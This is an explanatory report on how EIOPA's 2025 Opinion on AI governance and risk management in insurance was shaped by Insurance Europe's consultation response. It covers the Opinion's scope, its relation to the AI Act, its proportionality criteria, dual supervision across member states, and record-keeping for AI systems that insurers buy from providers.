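# Insurance Europe's response to EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI governance and risk management

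## What is EIOPA's Opinion, and which uses of AI does it cover?

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance authority, drafted an Opinion on how national supervisors should apply existing insurance law to the AI systems that insurers use. Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, sent EIOPA six pages of comments on the draft on 12 May 2025. Its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) supported the draft's aim, but argued that the draft could create new duties and was too vague on proportionality, the principle that controls should match the size, nature and risk of what they control. EIOPA adopted the final text, the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), on 6 August 2025.

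EIOPA is an independent EU authority. According to the Austrian financial supervisor FMA in *European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA)*, it began work on 1 January 2011, when it succeeded a committee of national insurance and pension supervisors. National authorities still supervise insurers day to day, and EIOPA works to get them to apply EU law consistently. Insurance Europe lobbies in Brussels on behalf of insurers and reinsurers. Its 39 members are national insurance associations.

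EIOPA consulted on the draft Opinion from 12 February to 12 May 2025 and held an online hearing on 8 April (EIOPA, 2025). Insurance Europe replied on the last day. When EIOPA announced the final Opinion in August, it also published an impact assessment, a feedback statement and a document answering the comments it had received (EIOPA, 2025). Some paragraph numbers changed between the draft and the final version. For example, EIOPA's assurance that the Opinion sets no new requirements moved from paragraph 2.7 to 2.8.

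### How far insurers use AI

EIOPA's case for acting began with how many insurers were using AI. Its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) draws on a May 2024 report in which 50% of the non-life insurers and 24% of the life insurers that responded already used AI, and a further 30% and 39%, respectively, expected to do so within three years. At that time, insurers mostly used simpler, more explainable algorithms. They built most systems in-house, though many also bought components from outside.

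Those figures are now out of date. On 2 February 2026 EIOPA published its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), based on answers from 347 undertakings (the Opinion's word for the insurers and intermediaries it covers) in 25 countries. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) that 65% had implemented generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Most of the implementations were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In its summary, EIOPA (2026) classed 64% of the reported uses as back-office work, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, and 36% as customer-facing tools, such as chatbots. About 49% of the undertakings had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

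The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because the first covers AI of any kind and the second only generative AI. They also differ in how much insurers rely on outside providers. For generative AI, insurers rely on them heavily, either buying finished products or building on models that someone else has trained. This matters for the dispute because such an insurer knows much less about its own system than one that wrote the code.

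EIOPA considered taking no action. It decided against this because national supervisors might interpret existing laws differently, and because insurers unsure of what supervisors expect might hold back investment or build controls that they would later have to rebuild. It also considered detailed guidance on particular uses of AI, but preferred a high-level text that firms could adapt. EIOPA expected the costs to be limited, partly because insurers must comply with the underlying legislation anyway. That reasoning holds only if the Opinion adds nothing to the legislation, which Insurance Europe disputes.

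### What the AI Act leaves to insurance law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. Its heavy duties concern high-risk systems and apply to both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. An insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model is both a provider and a deployer.

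The only high-risk category specific to insurance is risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. Insurers may also use high-risk systems that are not specific to insurance, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example of a high-risk use.

Most other insurance AI, including systems for motor and home pricing, claims handling, fraud detection and customer chatbots, is not classed as high-risk under the AI Act. For these systems, the Act requires firms only to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to promote AI literacy among staff, though it also encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Otherwise, according to paragraph 2.5 of EIOPA's final Opinion, the systems remain subject to existing sectoral legislation "without new requirements".

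The Opinion covers the remaining uses of AI. If an insurer uses the same machine-learning technique to price life policies and car policies, the Opinion covers only the car model, because the life model is a high-risk AI system. EIOPA excluded high-risk systems to avoid overlap with the AI Act, but insurance law applies to both models.

The boundary can shift, since the Commission may amend the list of high-risk uses under Article 7 of the Act. A provider may also conclude under Article 6(3) that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* that the provider must still register such a system in an EU database.

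When EIOPA published the Opinion, the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. For the group of high-risk systems that includes life and health pricing, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The legislators' main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher has since updated, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

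The delay did not cover the light duties. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, though the Omnibus softened it. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to life and health insurance pricing, and the Opinion excludes it. EIOPA evidently meant to exclude the high-risk category whether or not the Act's rules were in force, since the classification rules did not apply in August 2025 either. Insurance law still applies in full to these pricing models, but without EIOPA's guidance on how to interpret it for AI. This is odd because the Opinion already sets supervisory expectations for car insurers' pricing models, which legislators considered less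 dangerous.

Some life and health models may stay in that position beyond 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in service before the new date comes under the Act only once its design changes significantly. Insurers refit pricing models regularly, so whether these models come under the Act will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

### What counts as an AI system

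All of this applies only if a model is an AI system. In paragraph 2.10 of the final Opinion, EIOPA adopts the AI Act's definition: a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

The difficulty is that insurers have priced risk with statistical models for decades. In a linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics:

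z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here the x's might be the driver's age and the car's engine size, and a computer estimates the weights, the b's, from past data. A logistic regression uses the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to turn the same sum, z, into a probability, such as the probability that a driver will make a claim this year. In an everyday sense such a model infers its outputs from data, but few actuaries would have called it artificial intelligence.

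EIOPA addresses this in a footnote that quotes paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines on the definition. Under that paragraph, systems fall outside the definition if they are used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Many years of established use may indicate that a system does not go beyond such processing.

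The passage's reasoning suggests that an ordinary regression model for car insurance is not an AI system, but its wording, read strictly, exempts only tools that accelerate or approximate a regression and leaves the status of the regression itself undecided. Hybrid approaches are even harder to classify. Paragraph 3.26 of the final Opinion mentions insurers that use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model, but it is unclear from the footnote whether the resulting price is the output of an AI system. The European actuaries' association had asked for a clearer boundary between AI systems and traditional actuarial models in its reply to the draft, AAE's *EIOPA Consultation* (2025). EIOPA says that the Commission's AI Office may clarify the definition further, and that it is in contact with that office to give the insurance view.

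A car insurer can tolerate uncertainty about whether a model is an AI system. EIOPA adds in the same paragraph that insurance law requires adequate and proportionate governance of mathematical models either way, so the label affects which expectations a supervisor applies more than whether the insurer needs controls. The label matters more in life and health insurance, because a pricing model that is not an AI system cannot be a high-risk one, and the AI Act's duties will not apply to it.

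### The laws underneath, and the Opinion's own force

EIOPA rests its expectations on three main pieces of sectoral legislation, together with two detailed regulations that supplement them.

- Solvency II is the directive on insurers' capital, governance and risk management, and under its Article 41 an insurer must have an effective system of governance, proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its operations.
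- The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) concerns how firms design and sell insurance, and under its Article 25 they must run and review an approval process for products, proportionate to the nature of the product.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) concerns information technology risk in financial firms, and under its Articles 5 and 6 they must have an internal framework for governing and managing that risk.

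These rules are broad and do not depend on any particular technology. EIOPA observes that AI systems either did not exist or were not widely used when legislators approved the rules. The Opinion is EIOPA's guidance on how to interpret them now.

The Opinion has limited legal force. EIOPA issued it to national supervisors under Article 29(1)(a) of its founding Regulation, which concerns building a common supervisory culture and consistent supervisory practices. The Opinion sets out supervisory expectations, which describe what a supervisor expects a firm to do to comply with a law. These expectations are not themselves law, and the Opinion does not bind insurers.

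EIOPA could have issued guidelines, which are a stronger instrument than an opinion. Article 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010* (2010), which founded EIOPA, lists guidelines and recommendations separately from "other measures, including opinions". Like opinions, guidelines under Article 16 are not legally binding, but EIOPA's *Guidelines* page explains that supervisors and financial institutions must make every effort to comply with them. Each national authority also has two months to confirm whether it complies or intends to comply, and must give reasons if it does not, as the Finnish supervisor FIN-FSA explains in *Guidelines and recommendations issued by European Supervisory Authorities*. Article 29 attaches no such "comply or explain" duty to an opinion. A national supervisor can therefore leave the Opinion unused without formally explaining why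 to EIOPA, although EIOPA plans to look at supervisors' practices in August 2027, two years after publication.

An insurer would be unwise to ignore the Opinion. In a footnote to the impact assessment, EIOPA says that undertakings must comply with the framework their national authority applies. If that authority adopts the Opinion's expectations, it will apply them in ordinary supervision and can use its usual powers to enforce them. A supervisor who finds a car-pricing model with no documentation would not need to cite the Opinion, because Article 258 of the regulation that supplements Solvency II already requires insurers to keep adequate and orderly records of their business.

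### Two steps and six areas

The Opinion asks undertakings to first assess the impact that each AI system could have on customers and on the undertaking itself, then choose governance and risk management measures in proportion to that impact. A simple assessment is enough for systems with little foreseeable impact, but others need a fuller one. EIOPA calls uses with a greater assessed impact "higher risk uses". These are different from the AI Act's high-risk AI systems, which the Opinion excludes, and the similar terms caused some of the problems in the consultation.

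The measures fall into six areas: fairness and ethics, data governance, record-keeping about AI systems, transparency (including how well a firm can explain a system's results), human oversight, and technical soundness (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

Under paragraph 3.9 of the final Opinion, firms may use their existing risk management, model risk or product approval frameworks rather than build a separate one, as long as these reflect the Opinion's principles. An annex gives examples of impact indicators, records and fairness metrics, for illustration only. EIOPA took them from a 2021 report by its stakeholder group on digital ethics.

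In each of the six areas, EIOPA first cites existing law, then sets out what undertakings "should" do. Under data governance, for instance, it cites Article 82 of Solvency II, which requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating technical provisions, the sums an insurer sets aside to meet its obligations to policyholders. It then says that the data used to train and test an AI system should also be complete, accurate and appropriate, although some AI systems, such as fraud detection models and chatbots, do not calculate technical provisions. Insurance Europe objected to this kind of extension of a rule with a defined scope into an expectation for AI in general.

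## Does the Opinion create new duties or extend the AI Act?

In paragraph 2.7 of the draft, included in its *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025), EIOPA wrote that the Opinion "does not set out new requirements" and does not seek to extend the AI Act's requirements to all insurance uses of AI. Insurance Europe doubted that the rest of the text was consistent with this. It feared gold-plating, the usual term for adding requirements beyond those in the underlying legislation, though it did not use the term in its response.

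### "Should" and "high-risk"

EIOPA wrote "should" in almost every expectation in the draft. An opinion cannot bind insurers, but the supervisors who receive it have powers over insurers, and Insurance Europe warned that supervisors might treat the expectations as obligations. An insurer that did not meet an expectation would then have to defend itself, even if no statute required it to comply.

The federation could have chosen stronger examples. In draft paragraph 3.5, EIOPA wrote that undertakings "shall develop" proportionate measures, which is how legislation words an obligation. Insurance Europe quoted that sentence to object to a different phrase, and kept "shall" in its own suggested rewording. EIOPA also used "should" for binding duties. Article 46 of Solvency II requires insurers to have an effective internal control system, which EIOPA expressed as "shall have in place" in draft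 paragraph 3.28 and "should put in place" in draft paragraph 3.32. Both wordings remain in the final text. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "should" alone whether EIOPA is restating the law or adding to it.

Insurance Europe also complained that draft paragraph 3.23 pointed to example records for high-risk uses, which EIOPA had excluded from the Opinion. Insurance Europe got the wording wrong, since EIOPA wrote "higher risk AI use cases" in that paragraph. But the complaint was fair, because the paragraph referred to example records in Annex I, and their heading used "high-risk", the AI Act's term for systems outside the Opinion's scope. EIOPA also used "high-risk" in paragraph 3.14, on fairness metrics.

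Insurance Europe therefore asked whether EIOPA meant to apply the AI Act's risk management system for high-risk AI to every use of AI in insurance, or only to uses that fall within Solvency II, the IDD and DORA.

The suspicion was reasonable, because the Opinion resembles the AI Act in two ways that Insurance Europe did not mention. Articles 10 to 15 of the Act, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems, cover data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Five of the Opinion's six areas have nearly the same headings, and only fairness and ethics has no article of its own. The closer parallel is with Article 86, under which a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. In draft paragraph 3.27, EIOPA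 likewise expected undertakings to clarify, when a customer asks, how an AI system influenced a decision with a material impact on that customer.

Still, the Opinion covers subjects from the AI Act without adopting the Act's legal mechanisms. It requires no conformity assessment before an insurer uses a system and no entry in an EU database, and an insurer that ignored it would not be breaking the Act. EIOPA therefore did not extend the Act itself. It is harder to say whether the Opinion's expectations go beyond insurance law.

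### The request for a legal source

Insurance Europe argued that insurers need no further rules because Solvency II, the IDD, DORA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already enable them to manage AI properly. It said new obligations would hamper innovation without protecting consumers any better. It asked EIOPA to name the law behind each element of the Opinion and to delete any element that no law explicitly covered, or at least mark it as a suggestion that was not part of "any legal requirements or supervisory expectations".

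That test is demanding because hardly anything in Solvency II or the IDD explicitly covers AI, which is why EIOPA wrote the Opinion. Applied strictly, the test would have removed most of the text or reduced it to a list of suggestions.

The federation made a milder version of this request in its comments on fairness, data governance and transparency. It asked EIOPA to confirm that the whole of each section applied only within the scope of the laws cited in that section's opening paragraph. In the data governance section, those laws concern data for underwriting and reserving, data for calculating technical provisions, and the testing of insurance products. On the federation's reading, the expectations about data would apply to a model that prices car insurance but not to one that flags suspicious claims.

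Paragraph 3.7 of the Opinion bases all six areas on general provisions, including the duty in Article 41 of Solvency II to have an effective system of governance. This supports EIOPA's position on insurers, since an insurer whose badly trained model flags honest customers for fraud is arguably not governing itself effectively. The support is weaker for brokers, because Solvency II does not cover intermediaries, though the Opinion does. Article 17 of the IDD requires brokers to act honestly, fairly and professionally, but deriving a duty to use complete and accurate training data from that takes a broad reading.

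The AAE, the European actuaries' association, did not share Insurance Europe's concern and wrote that the draft avoided "unnecessary additional requirements". BETTER FINANCE, which represents investors and users of financial services, including life insurance policyholders, made the fullest case against the federation. Commain, in *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation*, agreed that the Opinion should add nothing to the legislation. But insurers must already keep orderly records of their business, and he argued that keeping records of AI when it becomes part of that business is "merely the logical extension of existing legislation". He also asked how a supervisor could review an insurer's risk assessment if the insurer had documented nothing.

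Commain's argument establishes that an insurer must keep some records about its AI, but not which ones. EIOPA expects appropriate records of the data used to train a model, whereas nobody thought that adequate records of a claims department included everything its staff had learned from. A supervisor cannot interview a model, which is a good reason to treat it differently. But whether EIOPA is interpreting the law here or adding to it depends on how broadly one reads the word "adequate", and Insurance Europe and Commain read it differently.

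### EIOPA's reply and the changes it made

EIOPA answered the respondents in a feedback statement. According to the summary in DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), several respondents shared the worry about "should", especially for small businesses and low-risk systems, and wanted the Opinion to count only as a recommendation. Others asked for more detail, such as standard documentation templates. EIOPA replied that it uses "should" the same way in other guidance and that the word does not imply a binding obligation.

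This is legally correct, but Insurance Europe was worried about what supervisors would do with the text. EIOPA's impact assessment gives some grounds for that worry. EIOPA lists a reduced need for supervisors to intervene as a benefit of the Opinion and expects it to follow from "compliance by the industry", a phrase that normally implies an obligation rather than a suggestion. The credit insurers' association ICISA read the final text in a similar way. Its *Understanding the Implications of Europe’s Latest AI Regulatory Guidance* advised insurers to study the Opinion carefully, although it was addressed to supervisors, because it was likely to affect what supervisors expect.

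EIOPA did revise much of the wording that had caused the trouble:

| Subject | Draft Opinion | Final Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2.7: does not seek to extend the AI Act's requirements to all insurance AI | 2.8: does not alter the scope of the AI Act or of existing insurance legislation |
| Measures to follow the impact assessment | 3.5: undertakings "shall develop" them | 3.5: undertakings "should develop" them |
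| Example records | 3.23: records that "should be kept" | 3.24: records that "could be kept" |
| Fairness metrics | 3.14: for "high-risk AI systems" | 3.15: for "higher risk uses of AI systems" |
| Heading of the example records | Annex I: "high-risk AI use cases" | Annex I: "higher risk uses of AI systems" |
| Status of Annex I | Examples to "illustrate practical ways" of applying the principles | "For illustrative purposes only", and not "prescriptive guidance" |

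The new paragraph 2.8 rules out the reading that the AI Act's high-risk regime applies to all insurance AI. It does not limit the expectations to the scope of Solvency II, the IDD and DORA, and EIOPA apparently does not think they are limited in this way. In DLA Piper's paraphrase, EIOPA's references to these laws do not change their scope, but principles such as fairness, human oversight and data governance "must be applied proportionately even by operators not subject to those rules". If the paraphrase is accurate, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Opinion only interprets existing law. A firm has no duties under a law that does not apply to it, so the expectation needs another source, and the federation's objection still stands on this point.

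The change from "should" to "could" affects only the list of examples. In paragraph 3.23 of the final Opinion, EIOPA still writes that undertakings "should keep appropriate records" of training data, testing data and modelling methods. The annex has new disclaimers, but one entry still refers to recording training data for high-impact applications as "this requirement".

Elsewhere, "should" remains the usual verb in the final Opinion. EIOPA removed several instances from the section on human oversight, but replaced them with flat statements. In the draft, board members "should be responsible" for the use of AI, but in the final text they "are responsible" for it, which if anything sounds stricter. EIOPA also added expectations that were not in the draft. For example, under paragraph 3.37 of the final Opinion, undertakings that test an AI system should assess its potential connections to other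 AI systems.

EIOPA also did not identify which law each expectation comes from. Each of the six sections cites legal provisions in its opening paragraph but does not match them to individual expectations. Insurance Europe had asked EIOPA to separate what follows from DORA from what follows from Solvency II in the section on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In a small improvement, paragraph 3.34 of the final Opinion now specifies which DORA articles deal with risk management frameworks and which with business continuity, but the expectations that follow it are still not labelled by law.

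Insurance Europe made the same request about the transparency section, mistakenly saying that draft paragraph 3.24 cited both Solvency II and DORA. The paragraph cited the IDD and the regulations that supplement Solvency II and the IDD, as final paragraph 3.25 still does, so EIOPA did not drop DORA as a basis for the section.

Insurance Europe had also asked EIOPA to use the terms used in existing legislation. EIOPA replaced "users" of high-risk systems with "deployers", the AI Act's term. Insurance Europe wanted "responsible use" removed because the IDD and Solvency II set no such general requirement. EIOPA kept the phrase, but undertakings' measures now need only "aim to ensure" responsible use.

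### What it would cost

Insurance Europe wrote that the cost and effort of implementing the Opinion would be "significant", whichever reading of its scope was correct. EIOPA expected the impact to be "limited", and neither organisation gave a figure.

In its impact assessment, EIOPA accepted that insurers would spend more on governance measures and might lose competitiveness if they had to wait for the benefits of AI until those measures were ready. Supervisors would also have to train staff. EIOPA used the word "significant" for the compliance costs of detailed guidance on particular uses of AI, the option it rejected. It used the same word for what insurers might have to spend if guidance came only later.

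Insurance Europe's position on costs fits a little awkwardly with its statement that insurers' governance and risk management frameworks already reflect the Opinion's principles. If they do, most of the expense would presumably come from documenting and demonstrating, for each system, what insurers already do. That could still be a lot of work for a company with dozens of small models. Cost estimates from a handful of insurers, large and small, would have been more useful to EIOPA than adjectives.

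### Two supervisors for one insurer

Insurance Europe's warning about dual supervision concerns who enforces the rules. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act in each member state. Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor takes this role for high-risk systems that financial institutions use in direct connection with financial services (European Commission, *Article 74*). Article 74(7) allows a member state to choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination.

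Insurance Europe observed that some countries were likely to choose an authority other than their insurance supervisor, possibly their data protection authority, to supervise insurers' high-risk systems under the AI Act. The insurance supervisor would then supervise only the systems that the Opinion covers. In its summary of the response three days later, Insurance Europe (2025) asked EIOPA to acknowledge this possibility and explain how supervisors would manage overlaps.

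Member states have since taken different approaches. Germany followed the default. Its implementing law made the financial supervisor, BaFin, responsible for market surveillance of the financial sector's AI systems from 29 July 2026, as reported in PwC's *KI-Systeme des Finanzsektors werden ab sofort überwacht* (2026). But the government's bill limited BaFin to AI in "direct connection" with a regulated financial activity. According to a Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, wanted to strike the word "direct". *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), from the banking associations' body Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, points out that AI for personnel matters would go to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Under that division, an insurer would answer to BaFin for its life-pricing model and to the Bundesnetzagentur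 for its CV-sorting software.

Poland chose the arrangement that Insurance Europe had warned about, but with a new body instead of the data protection authority. According to Brandsit's *Germany is bringing AI under financial supervision*, Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems, promulgated on 27 July 2026, creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence that includes a representative of the financial supervisor. The commission is the country's sole market surveillance authority, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority*.

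Other countries are further behind. As of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's national implementation. Cyprus had given the whole task to its Commissioner of Communications. A Dutch bill would name ten sectoral authorities, including both of the country's financial supervisors.

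The overlap can be worse than Insurance Europe described, because two authorities may supervise the same system. Insurance law applies to a life-pricing model even though the Opinion does not, so from December 2027 a Polish life insurer will have to satisfy both the new commission and the insurance supervisor about that model. The default in Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems, so an ordinary customer chatbot may also come under two authorities, with one enforcing the AI Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine and the other applying the Opinion to everything else about it.

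EIOPA could not have prevented any of this, because member states choose their own AI Act authorities. It could have advised insurance supervisors on what to do when the AI Act authority disagrees with them about whether a model is high-risk, and therefore about whether the Opinion covers it, but the final Opinion contains no such advice. In paragraph 4.2 EIOPA promises only to keep working with national authorities on the "smooth implementation" of the rules on AI in insurance, which it had already promised in the draft.

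## How should the expectations vary with risk?

Insurance Europe also criticised EIOPA's treatment of proportionality, calling the criterion in draft paragraph 3.5 "vague and undefined". It wanted EIOPA to recognise different requirements for customer-facing and internal uses, for deployers and providers, and for generative AI (which produces text or images) and older machine learning. It also wanted more emphasis on the burden on smaller firms.

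### The two-step method

EIOPA's final Opinion keeps the draft's two steps but gives more detail on each. Paragraph 3.2 now allows the first step, the risk assessment, to be "relatively simple and streamlined" where little impact is foreseeable. Undertakings must therefore judge a system's likely impact before the assessment. In practice, they will probably screen every system quickly and fully assess only some.

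Paragraph 3.3 contains the criteria that concern customers:

- how much data the system processes, and how sensitive the data are
- how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones
- how far it can act autonomously
- whether customers deal with it, or the firm uses it purely internally and for no decisions that directly affect them
- what harm it could do to an individual, for example through discrimination
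- whether the line of business is compulsory by law or important for financial inclusion, meaning people's access to basic financial services.

In the final text, EIOPA added the number of customers and whether a use is customer-facing or internal as criteria. It also added a criterion about personal data that insurers need for underwriting, such as a customer's age, but did not explain whether needing such data raises or lowers the assessed impact.

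Paragraph 3.4 adds prudential factors, which concern the undertaking itself. The undertaking should consider whether the system supports critical activities and how it could affect the undertaking's finances, legal obligations and reputation. Using a model to estimate an insurer's reserves could therefore be higher-risk even if no customer deals with the model.

The second step, in paragraph 3.5, is for the undertaking to choose measures based on that assessment. The draft had tied them to the "nature, scale, and complexity" of the use, so the final version at least makes clear what the measures should be proportionate to. The aim is still "responsible use", although Insurance Europe objected to the phrase. Paragraph 3.6 adds that expectations for systems with a low or very limited impact "would be very limited". In the draft, EIOPA had said only that such systems would require "lower" measures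 than riskier ones.

EIOPA still sets no thresholds. It does not say how many customers count as many, or how to weigh a large number of customers against harmless data. The 2021 expert-group report behind the Opinion's annex, published by EIOPA (2021), goes further. It grades each indicator as high, medium or low, then combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
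|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium likelihood | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low likelihood | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Each firm decides how much weight to give each indicator, so two insurers could rate the same system differently in good faith. The AAE worried instead that the "severity" and "likelihood" headings in the annex might lead firms to put numbers on matters that are better judged qualitatively.

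### Are the criteria too broad?

Insurance Europe objected that some criteria in draft paragraph 3.3, such as the amount and sensitivity of data, do not appear in the AI Act. That is not quite true, since *Article 7*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to consider the nature and amount of the data and the system's autonomy, among other things, when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Even if the criteria were missing from the Act, it would not matter much, because EIOPA based the Opinion on insurance law and Insurance Europe itself did not want the AI Act extended to these systems.

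A better objection would have been that the criteria come partly from data protection law, which is not part of the Opinion's stated legal basis. According to the 2021 report, the expert group modelled its assessment of customer impact closely on EU guidelines for data protection impact assessments. For the impact on firms, it relied mainly on the risks that insurers already examine in their own risk and solvency assessment under Solvency II. Insurers should therefore be able to reuse much of their existing work. Insurance Europe had asked EIOPA to refer explicitly to sectoral legislation in draft paragraph 3.4, but the final criteria contain no such references.

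Insurance Europe's objection to the non-discrimination criterion was more serious. It argued that any AI system that affects customers, directly or indirectly, could discriminate against someone, so all such systems "would have to be classified as high-risk".

That does not follow, because EIOPA asks undertakings to consider the criterion alongside others, and possible harms vary in severity and likelihood. The 2021 report also grades this indicator. For example, a system rates high if it uses large new datasets that favour one ethnic group, and low if it uses a simple, explainable algorithm and a small, balanced dataset that the insurer knows well. A customer-facing system can therefore get a low rating for discrimination.

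The report lets a firm decide whether a single indicator is enough to make a use high-risk. A strict supervisor could still press an insurer to treat one as enough, and the final Opinion doesn't rule this out. EIOPA even widened the criterion from the right to non-discrimination to any adverse impact on the individual.

According to DLA Piper's summary, EIOPA replied that the AI Act's high-risk classification has its own legal meaning and consequences, independent of the Opinion's impact assessment. A poor result in the assessment therefore cannot make a system subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it does lead to stricter supervisory expectations.

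The actuaries were more worried that firms would treat too few systems as risky. The AAE supported the Opinion's scope but pointed out that uses outside the AI Act's high-risk category can still matter greatly to customers. AI in motor or home insurance might affect access to essential services, and a system that settles non-life claims "may have life-altering financial consequences". It asked EIOPA whether such cases call for stronger governance. EIOPA did not name any uses that always do, but the criteria suggest stronger governance for motor insurance, which is compulsory, and for any system that can refuse a large claim.

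### Internal uses and generative AI

EIOPA accepted the distinction between customer-facing and internal uses, but as one of several criteria. Its wording also covers fewer uses than "internal" suggests. For example, customers never see a fraud-detection model, but if its warning leads the insurer to delay a claim, the model contributes to a decision that directly affects a customer.

Commain, writing for BETTER FINANCE, warned that "seemingly trivial" internal uses may disrupt services to customers. He wanted insurers to carry out and document a proper assessment before treating any system as low-risk. EIOPA's streamlined assessment is a reasonable compromise if the insurer writes down why it expected little impact. Otherwise a supervisor cannot check the judgement that justified the lighter treatment.

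EIOPA did not make generative AI a separate category, for good reason. The same language model can summarise office memos or advise customers on their cover, and a mistake does far more damage in the second case. An older machine-learning model that sets premiums can do more harm than either. But technology affects how likely a system is to fail. The 2021 report lists complexity and novelty as indicators of likelihood, because complex models are hard to test exhaustively and firms have little experience with new ones. By those indicators, generative AI would often get a higher rating than an older model doing the same job. Insurance Europe presumably did not want that result, since elsewhere in its response it asked for more flexibility for generative AI.

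### Smaller firms

Insurance Europe asked for more stress on proportionality, citing the Commission's drive to simplify rules, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA replied that it would limit the burden for both small businesses and low-risk systems. In the final text, EIOPA explicitly promises very limited expectations only for low-risk systems. A firm's size matters indirectly, through the number of customers affected and through Article 41 of Solvency II, which ties governance to the scale of an insurer's operations.

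The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) pointed out in its reply to the draft that a small insurer might use AI in claims management in a way that could materially affect policyholders' lives. It is then unclear whether the controls should reflect the insurer's size or the system's impact. The *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (October 2025), which is the work of an AAE working group and not an agreed position of the association, treats the two as complementary but leaves open what to do when they conflict. EIOPA's criteria favour impact, and rightly, because a wrongly refused claim hurts the customer just as much when the insurer is small.

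The simplification drive later produced Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, which took a similar approach to high-risk systems. Small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies may submit simplified technical documentation on a form the Commission is to draw up. Providers may also scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, but must keep the rigour and level of protection needed to comply with the Act. The relief therefore mainly affects how firms organise and document compliance. EIOPA could have offered small insurers a similar concession, such as a short standard form for low-impact systems, but the final Opinion does not include one.

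EIOPA did make one practical concession to small firms. Commain had said that they may lack the staff for effective oversight and may need to outsource roles such as AI officer, and he asked EIOPA to set expectations for such cases. Paragraph 3.31 of the final Opinion allows undertakings to outsource certain oversight functions, but they remain responsible for them.

### Systems that insurers buy

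EIOPA expects records of training data, but Insurance Europe replied that an insurer that deploys a system bought from a provider may never see that data or the code. It asked for separate record-keeping expectations for deployers and argued that taking "reasonable steps" to obtain relevant information from the provider should be enough.

Insurance Europe added that providers are legally required to share documentation about their products, but this part of its argument is weak. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions and information, and requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them. But the Opinion covers systems outside the high-risk category, and an insurer that buys a finished chatbot may have no right to documentation unless its contract grants one.

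Commain wrote that the distinction between developers and deployers may matter for regulation and operations but is "totally irrelevant" to customers. He argued that an insurer must remain liable for damage caused by its use of AI, whoever built the system. He based this liability on Article 49 of Solvency II, which is a slight stretch. That article keeps insurers responsible for their duties under the directive when they outsource, but it does not itself give customers a claim for damages. His main point is still sound, because the customer has a contract with the insurer and usually none with the software company.

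The two positions are compatible. Insurance Europe did not ask to be freed from responsibility towards customers, and Commain accepted that record-keeping duties could differ between developers and deployers.

EIOPA combined them in a new paragraph, 3.11. Undertakings are "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, including those from third parties. They should obtain adequate information and assurances from the provider about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and about the data used to train and test it. If the provider's intellectual property rights make some measures difficult, undertakings should reduce the resulting risks in other ways, such as contract clauses, external audits, and their own testing and monitoring.

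This is stricter than what Insurance Europe proposed. An insurer that asks for information and is refused has taken a reasonable step, but under paragraph 3.11 it must still compensate for what it does not know. The working group of the Actuarial Association of Europe called the suggested measures "appropriate and pragmatic". The measures may be difficult for a small insurer that buys from a large technology company and has little power to negotiate audit rights. Testing is the most realistic substitute for such an insurer, because it can test a system's answers without seeing the code.

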